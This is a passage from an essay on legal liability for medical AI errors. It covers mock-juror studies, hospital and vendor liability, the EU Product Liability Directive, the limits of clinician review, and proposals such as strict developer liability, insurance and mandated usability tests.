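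Jurors may judge physicians' use of AI differently from lawyers. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. Participants were more lenient if the physician had followed an AI's advice to give standard care than if the physician had rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not lead to similar leniency. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too.

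Courts also see an unrepresentative set of disagreements. In the earlier screening example, the AI flagged 108 of 1,000 patients, and nine of those had the disease. A radiologist who dismissed all 108 flags would be right 99 times, but only the other nine patients could sue over a missed diagnosis. If she fears those lawsuits, she may order follow-up tests for everyone the AI flags, including patients whose scans she confidently reads as normal.

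Court decisions still offer limited guidance. In 2024, Mello and Guha reviewed US cases about injuries from medical software and found that few involved AI, so lawyers were relying mostly on cases about older software and devices.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own, for example if its audit showed that an AI scribe's error rate had doubled and nobody acted. In the US, many physicians who work in hospitals aren't employees, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable for their decisions.

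Vendors can be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and a vendor that properly warned the doctor can argue that the decision was the doctor's. Contracts may also shift the cost of claims from the vendor to the hospital. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

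### Is a clinician's review an effective safeguard?

Review can work as these rules assume only if the clinician knows the real basis for the output, has enough time to check it and can recognise a mistake. Each of these conditions is often unmet. The reasoning on the screen may not be what produced the answer. The shorter check described earlier took 14 minutes, so a doctor who asked ten questions a day would spend two hours and 20 minutes checking the answers. The junior clinicians who looked for hallucinations found fewer than one in six. Ashoo compares results like these with the federation's policy and concludes that neither physicians' review nor AI training can be assumed to protect patients reliably.

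Defenders of the rules can reply that the clinician's review is only one of several safeguards. This is a good defence of the EU's approach, because Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and risk management. The argument is weaker for the US exemption, since the clinician's review is the reason FDA review is not required.

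Holding doctors responsible gives patients someone who answers for their care, which matters to those who want an explanation or an apology. But the expectation of blame improves doctors' checking only if more effort would reveal the error, and the junior clinicians found no more hallucinations when the stakes were higher.

Doctors already take responsibility for decisions based on tests they can't repeat. A doctor who acts on a potassium result doesn't rerun the sample, because she can rely on the laboratory, which is answerable for the result's accuracy. Her duty is to notice when the result doesn't fit the patient, for instance when the potassium is dangerously high but the patient is well and the heart tracing is normal.

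### Moving duties to hospitals and developers

Medical AI could work the same way. The vendor would answer for the accuracy it advertised, the hospital for local validation and monitoring, and the clinician for errors that a reasonable colleague would have noticed. Each would be responsible for what they can control. A clinician, for example, can't retrain a model and may not know that its accuracy has fallen.

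Critics could object that clinicians would check less if somebody else paid for the mistakes. In an invented example, an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 40% of them, so 60 are missed. If the new rules led the vendor and hospital to cut the errors to 70, but clinicians then caught only 30%, 49 would be missed. With 70 errors, patients would still be better off than before unless clinicians caught fewer than about 14%. However, liability might not make vendors improve their products this much. Small hospitals might also stop using helpful tools if they had to validate each one themselves.

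A stricter proposal would make developers pay for injuries caused by their systems, whether or not they were careless. Developers could spread the cost across their customers. If a tool caused one serious injury per 100,000 uses and the average compensation was $1 million, that would add $10 to the price of each use. The cost could drive companies away from rare diseases, where errors may be more common and few customers would share it. Courts would also have to decide how much the AI contributed to an injury when a doctor made the final decision, perhaps for a patient outside the product's intended use. If a hospital has modified an open-weight model, it may be unclear who counts as the developer.

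Insurance can spread the cost of injuries without settling who was at fault. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wants governments to encourage insurance coverage for AI (CPME (2024)). New Zealand already compensates patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence. Such a scheme could pay a patient harmed by an error that nobody could reasonably have caught. But it gives vendors little reason to prevent errors unless their contributions rise with the injuries their products cause.

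Regulators could also require developers to show that clinicians' review works. The FDA already notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. It could make such tests a condition of the exemption and require developers to include wrong recommendations and measure the share of them that clinicians reject. If 100 clinicians each judged one wrong recommendation, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Developers would object to the cost, especially if they had to repeat the test after every major update. A developer that can't afford the test could still seek FDA authorisation for its product as a device.
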